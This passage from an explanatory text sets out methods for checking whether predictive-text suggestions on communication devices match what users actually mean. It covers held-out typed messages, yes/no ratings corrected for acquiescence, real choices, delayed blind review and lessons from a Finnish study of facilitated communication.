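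Another proposal is to judge a message by whether it achieved what the user wanted. This works well for requests. If coffee arrives when the user had already decided on tea, something went wrong. But an opinion about soup has no such result to check. Even with requests, a partner who knows the user well may bring tea whatever message the device produces, so getting the tea doesn't show that the message was right.

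### Comparing the estimate with other evidence

Developers can check an estimate most directly against unassisted messages that they never use for training or estimation. If 62 of 100 such messages are favourable, the margin of error is about 10 points, which rules out an estimate of 80% but doesn't distinguish 60% from 55%. This check also covers only what people type unaided. If a user skips compliments to save effort, a correct estimate of what they had in mind would look too high.

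Users can avoid much of the typing by answering the same question through another channel. They might rate the meal, point to a face or gesture yes or no. In the Finnish study, two children's speech or independent writing contradicted what they typed with a helper. But some people tend to say yes to any question. Developers can measure this by asking "Did you like it?" on a random half of occasions and "Did you dislike it?" on the rest. Suppose a user likes 60% of meals, and says yes 20% of the time when they mean no. The first question gives 68% liking (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) and the second gives 48% (0.6 × 0.8). The 20-point gap equals the tendency to say yes, so developers can correct for it. Whoever reads the gestures shouldn't know what the device logged about the meal.

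Choices with real consequences are harder to dismiss as politeness. The kitchen could offer two dishes and serve the one the user picks, with no suggestions on the screen. Developers can then count how often their estimate predicted the choice. They would need at least 15 correct predictions out of 20 to be reasonably sure that the estimate beats a coin toss. People also choose food for their health, or because a friend is having it, so a wrong prediction doesn't prove that the estimate of their taste is wrong. The method doesn't suit decisions that are hard to reverse, such as where to live.

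A delayed review can test whether people stand by the suggestions they accepted. Some days later, the user sees an unlabeled mixture of accepted and typed sentences and says whether each was what they meant and whether they agree with it. If they disown 30% of the accepted sentences and 5% of the typed ones, the suggestions may have led them to say things they didn't mean. The typed sentences provide a baseline, since people also forget what they meant or change their minds. Even without labels, users may recognize an accepted sentence because it contains a word they never type, such as "delicious". A user who has heard their device speak the same praise of a soup for months may also endorse it because it has become familiar.

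### Who decides whether the result is right

Each check takes time and energy that the user could spend on conversation. Saloviita and colleagues shortened their tests after a pilot tired both the children and the helpers. A switch user can give 20 ratings, each requiring two selections, in under five minutes, so frequent ratings and an occasional longer test are more realistic than running every check. The user should be able to stop at any point without losing the device or its suggestions.

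A relative's or clinician's opinion that the messages seem right may not be independent evidence, although asking them would save the user trouble. In the Finnish schools, staff and families agreed that facilitated communication was reliable, and staff judged six of the children to be of normal or superior intelligence because of what they had typed. Their agreement was very weak evidence because it rested on messages the helpers had produced. A relative who writes the profile behind a device's suggestions, as in the example from Griffiths and colleagues, is similarly likely to find the results convincing.

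Relatives and staff can still contribute facts, such as that the user left the soup untouched. The user should decide what those facts mean, and if the user's answer remains unclear, developers should record the preference as unknown instead of filling in someone else's guess. It also helps to agree beforehand on what result would lead to a change. When Saloviita and colleagues reported their findings, one school stopped using facilitated communication and the other continued using it.

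| Check | What it compares | What failure looks like | Version of intent it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card test, including rare words | The message received and one that only the user was given | The device's likely phrase arrives instead | Message in mind, when someone else supplies it |
| Task outcome | What the user decided to ask for and what happened | The user wanted tea and got coffee | Message in mind, for requests |
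| Unassisted messages set aside | The estimate and later text typed without suggestions | The estimate is well above or below the share in that text | Unaided message |
| Another channel | Assisted comments and private ratings or gestures | The text praises meals that the user rated badly | Message in mind, if asked at the time |
| Delayed review, source hidden | How often the user disowns accepted and typed sentences | They disown accepted ones much more often | Endorsed message |
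| Real choices | Predicted and actual choices | Predictions do no better than chance | Considered view, if the user had time and information |
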